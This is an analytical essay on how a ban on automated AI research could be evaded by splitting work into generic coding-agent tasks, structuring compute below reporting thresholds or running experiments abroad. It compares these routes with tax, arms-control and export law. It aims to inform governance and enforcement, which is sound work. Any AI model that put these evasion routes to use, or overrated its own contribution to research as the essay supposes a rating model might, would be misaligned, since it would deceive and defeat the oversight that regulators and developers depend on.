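Tax authorities have the longest experience with plans in which every step is legal. In the 1920s, Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within a week and took the shares herself. This complied with the wording of the rules on corporate reorganizations, but in 1935 the Supreme Court decided that it was not a reorganization, because the second company had no business except passing on the shares.

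Courts have since developed the step transaction doctrine, an anti-avoidance rule that lets them treat formally separate steps as one. Under its three tests, they may ask whether the steps were parts of a single plan to reach a certain result, whether any one step would have been pointless without the others, or whether the taxpayer was bound from the start to take the later steps.

These tests would give different answers about the company's project. All three tasks belong to a single plan for a cheaper training method. But the faster data loader would be worth having anyway, so it does not depend on the rest, while that particular curve would be wanted only as part of the research. The binding-commitment test would rarely be met, because researchers drop ideas that fail. A drafter who borrowed the doctrine would probably want only the single-plan test.

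A related rule, the economic substance doctrine, has been part of the tax code since 2010. It requires a transaction, or a series of them, to change the taxpayer's position meaningfully apart from tax and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a telecommunications company had tried to exploit a gap in the 2017 tax reform through a series of steps called Project Soy. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the court denied a $2.4 billion deduction and imposed a 40 percent penalty. Steptoe, another law firm, says the judges examined the plan as a whole, even though some steps might have been ordinary business transactions on their own.

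The losing side made much the same argument as the company's lawyers, who say that each task is legal. Alston & Bird (2026) think that after this decision a taxpayer may no longer be able to defend an integrated plan just by defending its parts.

But the ruling also shows that such a doctrine can still be unsettled after 90 years. Alston & Bird find no clear test in it for when the doctrine applies. Davis Polk see little useful guidance in it and a tension with a recent Tax Court decision. The panel was divided, and in August the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case before all its judges, though three of them wanted to. Companies can live with this uncertainty when the worst outcome is a large bill, but it is much harder to justify in a criminal statute with a 20-year sentence.

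### Purpose in arms control, export law and treaties

Weapons treaties use a general purpose criterion, which forbids anything intended for a banned purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats all toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them as chemical weapons unless they are held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists because industry needs millions of tonnes of it, but the convention still forbids filling a bomb with it. The Novichok nerve agents were missing from the lists until 2020, but making them as weapons was already illegal.

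The convention's drafters also dealt with splitting. A binary shell holds two less dangerous chemicals that mix after firing to form a nerve agent. The convention therefore covers chemicals, munitions and special equipment "together or separately", so a country cannot evade it by keeping the parts in different warehouses. It also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, so spreading the stock over several laboratories does not raise the limit.

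A similar clause for AI would cover any task that somebody intends as part of restricted research. The reference to quantities would also be useful, because if a firm that sells an accounting program trained 5,000 small language models in a year, its stated purpose would be hard to believe. Chemists can usually tell whether someone is making a pesticide or a weapon from the product and the amount, but a training method that halves costs is the same whether the company wants cheaper service for its customers or a more capable model, and it may well want both. The criterion would work only if the law first stated which purposes are permitted.

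The criterion also does not help inspectors decide where to look for the unlisted weapons it makes illegal. Routine inspections under the convention still depend largely on lists of chemicals and on production above certain amounts.

Export law places part of the burden on suppliers. Governments keep lists of goods that need an export license, and since the early 1990s many have added "catch-all" controls for unlisted goods. Under these controls, an ordinary pump needs a license if the exporter knows that it is for a missile program, or if the government has told the exporter that it may be. Under American rules, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly likely to be true, and courts can infer this awareness from a deliberate refusal to find out. Official guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind" when an order doesn't fit the customer's business.

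For task splitting, the government's power to inform suppliers is probably the most useful feature. A firm that sells coding agents and has seen only a data loader has nothing to be suspicious about. But an authority that receives information from several suppliers could recognize the project and tell all of them to stop serving it. (Some export controls also apply outside the country that issues them, which matters for experiments abroad.)

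The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith and to interpret the wording in light of a treaty's object and purpose. A government that helped its companies divide forbidden research into permitted pieces would have trouble defending this as good faith. However, the International Court of Justice has held that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist, so it helps to interpret a clause but cannot replace a missing one. The duty also binds only states, and many disputes never reach a court.

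The international whaling convention allows countries to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan issued permits on that basis for hunts in the Antarctic. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. The court examined whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, without deciding what Japan really intended. It noted that after killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. An inspector could use the same approach with a company that describes its experiments as routine maintenance, by comparing what the company did with what maintenance would require. Japan later left the convention and resumed commercial whaling, and most treaties similarly allow their parties to withdraw.

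### Splitting below a computing threshold

The AI rules that deal with splitting mostly concern computing, which can be added up like cash. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list "compute structuring", named after the offense of splitting cash deposits, among the risks of spreading a training run over many places.

The thresholds in the MIRI treaty apply to single training runs. Under its Article IV, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, countries would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, along with all training code. Smaller runs would need no oversight or approval. Article IV has no clause for adding up related runs, so a research project could consist of hundreds of experiments below 10^22 FLOP, none of which would have to be reported under that article. The project could still be restricted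 research under Article VIII, but the authorities would have to learn about it another way.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once the total computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, developers have to count the main training run, later fine-tuning and, in general, the computing they used to generate artificial training data. For example, a developer that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 2 × 10^24 for artificial data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though each stage is below it.

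This solves the problem for a model, because every stage contributes to the same final product. It is less clear how to apply it to research. A training method that comes out of 500 small experiments may go into one model, ten models or none, and an inspector would have to decide which model's total should include the experiments. A yearly limit for the whole company would avoid that question.

A recent correction to the MIRI treaty shows another way to deal with splitting. The treaty would require countries to register every cluster of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. The definition already covered chips in different places that work together over a network, so nobody could lawfully divide a large cluster into small ones for a joint training run. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that inspectors may not be able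 to prove a violation. If they found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger one.

MIRI's solution was to add a second limit to the definition. A cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100 chips. A cluster has to hold a model, or part of it, in memory to train it, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the old definition, a site with such chips could hold a large model and still count as small. The new limit would force an evader to use five times as many sites.

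Estimates of the extra cost differ. MIRI's post from April estimates that the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model would nearly double. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), the full analysis published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model at 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from a simulation based on published experiments with fewer sites and much smaller models, and Rahman extrapolates model size by a factor of 10 to 300. The finding that costs rise therefore seems more reliable than the size of the increase.

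Rahman acknowledges that a determined developer with enough money could continue even at double the price. The main benefit is that more sites require more purchases, buildings and technicians, and any of those technicians might report the operation. Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against companies but not against states, and considers monitoring internet traffic almost useless against either. Governments could audit organizations they suspect of buying chips in secret, just as investigators find money launderers who split deposits.

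The memory limit is a clever fix because an inspector can check it at a single site, without proving any link to the others. But it depends on the physical fact that training large models takes a lot of memory, and there seems to be no comparable property that every piece of a research project must have. Splitting research among AI agents also requires no more technicians and may add no people at all, so there may be no additional whistleblowers. The agents' logs could provide evidence instead if the company had to keep them.

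### The price of catching the small pieces

An alternative is to lower the threshold until each piece exceeds it. American authorities tried this with cash. Launderers were keeping transactions below the $10,000 reporting threshold, so in 1988 Congress allowed the Treasury to demand reports on smaller amounts in particular areas. In March 2025 FinCEN used this power to order money services businesses, which cash checks and transfer money, to report nearly every cash transaction above $200 in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border.

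One of those businesses was Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, and so had never filed a report. Under the order it would have had to file more than 2,000 a month. The owner estimated that, at 25 minutes each, the reports would take at least 14 extra hours a day, in a shop that usually has one person on duty. In the week the order applied there, about half or more of the customers who heard about the new rules left. A competitor five minutes away by car was outside the area the order covered.

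In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that blocks the order in one California district. The judges thought FinCEN had probably skipped a required public consultation and had failed to consider what the order would cost the businesses. They did not find that a $200 threshold is illegal in itself. *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, which represents the shop's owner, describes a new order from September with a $1,000 threshold. The new order covers parts of Texas and New Mexico but leaves out California and Arizona.

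Even the ordinary $10,000 threshold produces far more reports than law enforcement reads. Banks and other businesses filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, and a 2024 government audit found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports, according to a letter from lawmakers that Orrick (2026) summarizes. Some of the unread reports may still deter criminals or prove useful later. But Roland (2026) reported in July, in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, that members of both parties want a higher threshold. Part of the reason is that inflation makes a fixed dollar limit stricter every year, whereas a fixed limit on computing becomes looser.

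Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 small experiments a month and has to file a report on each, which takes 25 minutes. The reports would take about 4,200 hours a month, or the full-time work of 26 people. The company would presumably let its agents fill in the forms. The authority would then receive 10,000 forms a month from one company and would need some way to find the few that belong to the same project.

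Broad definitions can also restrict people they weren't meant to cover, as governments discovered with hacking tools. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The new entries covered systems for creating, operating or delivering software that gets around a computer's defenses, and the technology for developing such software.

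Security researchers do much of the same work to find flaws before criminals do. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, companies and researchers sent in hundreds of comments, most of them critical. They feared they would need an export license to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its own product. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of Japan's version of the control. The department did not adopt its proposal, and American negotiators went back to the group to get the wording changed.

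In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The United States published its rule only in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. The exemptions depend on purpose, much like the general purpose criterion, and they seem to have calmed most of the protest.

Article VIII of the MIRI treaty would probably start out too broad as well, since its wording covers a volunteer who speeds up a free mathematics library, just as the 2013 wording covered a researcher who reports a flaw. If the correction took four years again, the rule would burden honest programmers in the meantime, and AI companies would have a good argument against enforcing it at all. The division that interprets the treaty's definitions could act faster than 40 states that decide by consensus, which is one reason to have it.

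### What carries over to research

The rule that works best for cash requires a bank to add up a customer's deposits and ignore the customer's motives, so three deposits of $9,000 count as $27,000. This rule has no direct equivalent for research tasks, because nobody can add up a faster data loader, a comparison of two routines and a fitted curve without knowing how they fit together. It does have an equivalent for computing. A yearly limit on the computing a company uses for experiments would work like the one-tonne ceiling for chemicals. But computing measures only the size of the research, and valuable experiments can be small.

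The older laws depend on purpose for anything that cannot be added up, and purpose is harder to infer from behavior in software than in banking. Few people would buy eight checks for $9,500 at eight banks in one day without a reason for splitting the purchase. But programmers divide every large project into small tasks because these are easier to write, test and hand off, so the division alone does not prove an intent to evade the ban. An investigator would need the plan, messages in which managers discuss how to stay outside the ban, or an arrangement that makes no sense as engineering, such as withholding information that an agent needs to do its job well.

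Large companies do tend to write such things down. Project Soy had a name and a sequence of steps, and a company that wanted a legal opinion on its research plan would have to describe the plan to its lawyers, though legal privilege may keep that description from investigators. A duty to register each project as a whole, with its aim and budget, would help more, because a company that left out part of a project would be making a false statement, which prosecutors can prove much more easily than a purpose.

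Late enforcement also works better for tax than for AI research. A tax authority that uncovers a scheme years later can still collect the tax with interest and a penalty, but once a research project has produced a new method, no authority can take it back. An anti-avoidance rule for AI research would therefore have to work mostly by deterrence, and it would deter least where companies could easily offer a harmless explanation. For example, a company that had always organized its work in small, separate tasks could keep doing so after a ban and point to its history as proof that it had changed nothing.

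## What general-purpose coding agents already contribute to AI research

A company with a long record of giving generic jobs to general-purpose coding agents would have an even better excuse, because banks, game studios and weather services give these agents the same kind of job. The excuse only helps the company if such jobs produce real advances in AI. A few public cases and the AI companies' own figures show roughly how much they do.

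### A general optimizer that sped up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by testing changes and building on the promising versions. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts the agent may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each new version. In every round, AlphaEvolve takes some promising versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes to the code. The evaluator tests the changed programs, and AlphaEvolve discards those that fail. According to Google Cloud, which sells the tool, an evolutionary algorithm then selects the versions to combine and change in the next round.

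The user doesn't need to tell the agent what the program is for, but the score has to measure whatever the user cares about, such as the running time of a program, the length of a delivery route or the area of a circuit.

One of the programs Google gave AlphaEvolve was a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel has to divide them into blocks, and the best way to do this depends on their shape. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by experts.

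We can estimate the kernel's share of the training run from the two percentages. A program that runs 23 percent faster needs 1/1.23, or 81.3 percent, of its former time, which saves 18.7 percent. If this saving is 1 percent of the whole run, the kernel took up 1/18.7, or about 5 percent, of the run. If "23 percent" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share is a little over 4 percent. Either share seems reasonable for one kernel among many. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

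So a single request of this kind saves little. The hypothetical company wants to halve its training costs, which would take 69 separate savings of 1 percent each, because 0.99 to the 69th power is about 0.5. But agents can work on many programs at once, and some savings are bigger. AlphaEvolve made another kernel, common in language models, up to 32.5 percent faster.

The effect of a faster kernel also depends on the rule. The kernel performs the same multiplications in less time, so a company under a cap on the number of chips gains, because it can finish more training runs in a year. A limit expressed in FLOP stays as strict as before, since each run still needs the same number of FLOP.

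### The same request from different customers

Suppose three customers send a coding agent the same request, to make a function run as fast as possible on their chips while keeping its output within 0.1 percent of the original. The first customer's function updates the air pressure at every point of a weather map, a game studio's moves the joints of animated characters, and an AI company's multiplies matrices for a language model. In all three cases, the agent rewrites the function, checks the output, measures the time and tries again.

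Very large matrices of low-precision numbers in the code suggest a neural network, so an inspector or a supplier that monitors requests could probably rule out the game studio. But weather services now use neural networks too. They also couldn't tell from the function whether the company is training a new model or only running an old one faster for its customers.

Google advertises this breadth. Announcing AlphaEvolve's general release to cloud customers, Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius said it suits problems such as designing a microchip, planning a delivery network and optimizing the training of a large AI model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the launch, adds electricity grids and physics. According to daily.dev's summary of the update, the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing by 10.4 percent, and the payments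 company Klarna used it to double the speed at which it trains a transformer model. The summary also lists Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists and now trains its models of the forces between atoms four times as fast.

A ban on automated AI research, read literally, would cover Klarna and Schrödinger, because both used an AI system to make AI development more efficient. Neither is anywhere near building superintelligence. The MIRI treaty would probably exempt them, since its main category concerns methods for creating frontier models. However, a frontier developer could then adopt a training technique that a payments company had discovered legally.

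A ban that covered only specialized "AI research systems" would have missed the Gemini kernel. To cover it, the ban would have to depend on how the company used the faster code, for example whether it used the code to train a frontier model. The company knows this, and its code repository normally records it, but a firm that only supplies the agent may not know.

### Agents that run training experiments in a loop

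Besides engineering work such as writing kernels, general-purpose agents also find better ways for models to learn, which some might consider AI research proper. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a free project called autoresearch. It consists mainly of a file that prepares the data and computes the score, a file of code that trains a small language model, and a page of instructions in plain English. The user opens an ordinary coding agent and tells it to follow the instructions.

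The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes on a single chip, and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise restores the old code and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

Karpathy let the agent work on his own small-model project for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had found them on a smaller model, and they still worked on the bigger one. Both models were tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how many of the changes would help in training frontier models.

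Autoresearch has no component that a law could single out as an AI research system. Its agent is the same one that programmers use to build websites, and it does research because of a page of written instructions, which anyone could rewrite in an hour. In this respect, using a general-purpose agent is a plausible way to evade a ban.

The experiments are also very small. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP in five minutes. The MIRI treaty would require countries to report training runs from 10^22 FLOP, more than 80,000 times as much. A night of autoresearch would stay far below that threshold even if an authority added up all 100 runs.

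In April, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data, released a more ambitious agent called ml-intern. It reads papers and follows their references, looks for suitable training data, writes the training code, starts the runs and uses the test results to plan the next ones. In Hugging Face's demonstration, ml-intern raised a small open model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from about 10 to 32 percent in under ten hours. Unlike AlphaEvolve, ml-intern was built and named for machine learning, so a ban on specialized research systems would cover it. A company that wanted to avoid such a ban could give a general-purpose agent similar instructions.

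Some of these loops need much more human involvement than others. A 2026 survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement classifies the work by what the system improves, such as its answers, its training or the research process, and by how much people are involved, from every step to none. Industry already uses limited forms of self-improvement, in which a system refines something it can check. Open-ended self-improvement still faces shortages of computing power, models that degrade when they learn from their own output, and the need for some outside check on the results.

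According to the survey, systems improve most where that check is reliable. It ranks formal proofs highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are closer to the top because measured running time and error rates on unseen text are hard to dispute. This matters for a ban because the tasks that suit agents best are also the easiest to describe in generic terms. A company that can express its goal as a number doesn't have to tell the agent, or anyone else, why it wants to improve that number.

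### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it uses agents. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. It also reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

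The corresponding figures were more than 80 percent for May and eightfold for the second quarter. At that time Anthropic counted the lines of production code that its records could attribute to Claude. The records had gaps, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people had typed less than the figure suggests. Company leaders were already citing 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Part of the rise since then may come from a different way of counting.

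The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of their contribution to AI research. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer service interface for programmers by a factor of a thousand. These fixes count toward the total but have nothing to do with making models more capable. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. This would look like any other repair to an inspector, but the company's experiments depended on it.

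A 45-fold rise in code does not mean a 45-fold rise in research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this argument about the earlier eightfold figure in a post that some of his colleagues disagree with. Suppose that research needs coding and other work, such as thinking and reading results, in fixed proportions. An engineer who used to spend half the day on each can at most double their output if coding takes no time, because the other work still takes as long. Output could rise eightfold only if the other work took no more than an eighth of the day, and 45-fold only if it took under 11 minutes of an eight-hour day. Hardly any engineer's job was like that in 2024. Most of the additional code must therefore be work nobody would have done before, or be longer than it needs to be.

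Anthropic's other main figure, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", is meant to measure the research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives this share. It was 26 percent in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of a frontier company into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Epoch AI drew up the list from the literature and brainstorming, and presented it as a first attempt. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

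That is a real weakness, because a model may overrate its own contribution. Anthropic also had reasons to welcome a high number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the listing documents as making closing the loop (AI that builds better AI) the core of the business plan. Under a ban, the company would instead prefer a low number, and it could get one by changing the rating model's instructions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators inside the company monitor these measures, which would help in either case.

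According to KSL's report on the same publication, AI collaborated with people on over 90 percent of Anthropic's research work, and about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. But Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured. A law against "fully automated" AI research would therefore have prohibited none of the work Anthropic measured in August, even though Claude led a quarter of it.

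An Anthropic experiment shows how small the human role in AI research can be. In April, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, though their method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A lawyer could reasonably call this human-led research because people had set its direction.

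### Whether the research is getting faster

The best outside evidence that all this speeds up AI development comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI itself caused much of the acceleration.

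Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's staff disagreed on some points. The doubling also may not extend to messy tasks that nobody can grade automatically.

Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In its August risk report, the company described research as significantly faster thanks to AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two estimates use different baselines, since researchers already had AI help a year ago. METR still thought the public report understated the acceleration.

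According to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup in capability growth as of August. This does not directly contradict METR, whose data run until late October and include internal Anthropic information that no public benchmark reflects. But a large effect should eventually appear in public models.

Benchmarks may also fail to measure how well a model does actual work. Epoch AI has proposed regularly testing AI on real tasks from people's jobs, because ordinary benchmarks kept running into the same problems. In a first trial, the proposal's writer tested the best agents of the time on his or her own job. On research tasks, a model might reuse existing ideas, settle for its first attempt or overlook the key finding. It might also prefer its own output to better work by people, which would be another reason to be careful with Anthropic's 26 percent.

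Such weaknesses would make it hard for a company to hand over a whole research program and collect the findings, but they would matter much less for the generic-instruction route. When a company asks for faster code or a lower error rate, the evaluator determines which attempt is best, so a model that judges its own work badly does little harm. Running several hundred attempts also makes up for a model's tendency to settle for its first idea.

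Choosing what to try next is harder for agents, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models for a better next step. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model from November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. For now, a company that relied on agents would probably still want a person to set the direction, and under several of the American drafts this would also keep the work legal.

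### What a capability trigger would miss

Some proposals would apply restrictions once a model becomes good enough at AI research, rather than judge individual requests. AI companies' voluntary safety policies already contain such triggers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, places the model below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches this threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

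In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so a system can meet this goal and still fall below the "High" threshold. A law that used that threshold as its trigger would leave the intern unregulated, even though the generic-instruction route requires only well-defined tasks.

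The trigger is also based on a rating of the model, although much of the result depends on how people use it. AlphaEvolve achieved its 1 percent with Gemini models from early 2025, which nobody would have placed near such a threshold. The models proposed changes, but the result also depended on an evaluator to test them and on thousands of repetitions. Similarly, a rating for a single assistant is a poor guide to what a company can do with 30,000 of them.

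Someone must also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report in May, METR (2026) had objected that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially at an earlier stage of automation. Even evaluators with access to internal data can disagree with the company about a voluntary threshold, and disputes over a legal one would be fiercer because the company would have to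 stop work if it lost.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies automate, and proposes other metrics, such as the capital share of research spending. If a company spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on computing, the capital share is 75 percent, and it rises when agents replace staff. A company cannot change this number by rewording its agents' instructions. The share also rises when a company runs bigger experiments, so an authority could use it to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

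OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on the models themselves. Companies would agree not to go beyond certain levels of pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training) and other measures until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Such a limit would apply to a better model whether people or agents had found the method behind it, and however they had described the work, so none of the four routes would get around it directly.

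But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Agents could use generic instructions to improve that later stage, and a company's models could become much better at AI research while their pretraining loss stayed the same.

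### What companies must report in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report on risks from their internal use of models. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

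The law does not require companies to report how much of their research AI performs. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through one of several listed causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research is not a listed cause. If the share of a company's research led by AI rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, the company could leave this out of its summaries unless its own assessment linked the change to one of the listed dangers.

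An agent that speeds up a kernel is even less likely to appear there. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers cannot use them to follow the trend. Whitesides's draft is closer to what the authority responsible for a ban would need, because it includes a direct question about how much of the research AI did, but it depends on developers agreeing to testing. SB 53 is compulsory and already covers internal use, so a legislature could add this question to it with a short amendment. The companies would still define and count AI-led work themselves.

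## Running experiments in countries outside the agreement

A company that would have to report or stop its automated research at home could move the experiments to a country outside the agreement. How practical this is depends mostly on the size of the experiments. Almost any country has a data center that could house a server with eight AI chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs more than ten megawatts of power, and few countries outside the agreement would have a cluster that size available.

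### How much computing an innovation takes

The best measurement comes from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors had adopted in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. For each one, Barnett estimated the total computing used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Where the paper described the chips, Barnett also calculated their combined speed.

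Experiments can require very little compute. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for its experiments, on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could repeat all of those experiments in three and a half hours.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is on the order of 10^21 FLOP and would take the same eight chips roughly a week. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still need many chips at once. For ZeRO, a method of spreading a large model over many chips,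 the researchers used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

The figures leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and whatever companies keep secret, so the researchers surely used more computing than Barnett could count. But they also had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. A company with only eight chips would stop unpromising runs earlier and try more ideas on tiny models. The catalog also leaves out innovations in the later stages of training.

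Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computing, the number of operations required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A foreign partner would then need about $30 million of chips, at 2025 prices, for work that used to fit on one server.

### What small experiments miss

Barnett counts every innovation once, however much computing it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the savings and found that the biggest ones depend on model size.

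They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error rate. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the savings overlapped a good deal. Even after they allowed for better data and other things they did not test, the total gain for small models stayed below 100 times.

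Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage was about eightfold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and this rule account for 88 percent of the gains that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

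The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the figure of 352 is a very long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues, who made the original estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had looked for this dependence on scale in historical data and judged it negligible. The direct experiments seem to be better evidence that scale matters, but they don't establish how much it matters.

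The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the Transformer supports both. Its inventors needed very little computing to find it, but developers with the most computing gain the most from it. A company could discover such a method on one server abroad, then use it in a large training run at home.

The rule for dividing computing between model size and training text has a less encouraging history for anyone relying on small experiments. OpenAI researchers published a version in 2020 that recommended too little training text, partly because their test models were too small. Google DeepMind corrected it in 2022 after training more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. A foreign partner with eight chips might have arrived at the wrong rule and been unable to tell. Some innovations that help large models may even make small ones worse, and the partner would discard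 them.

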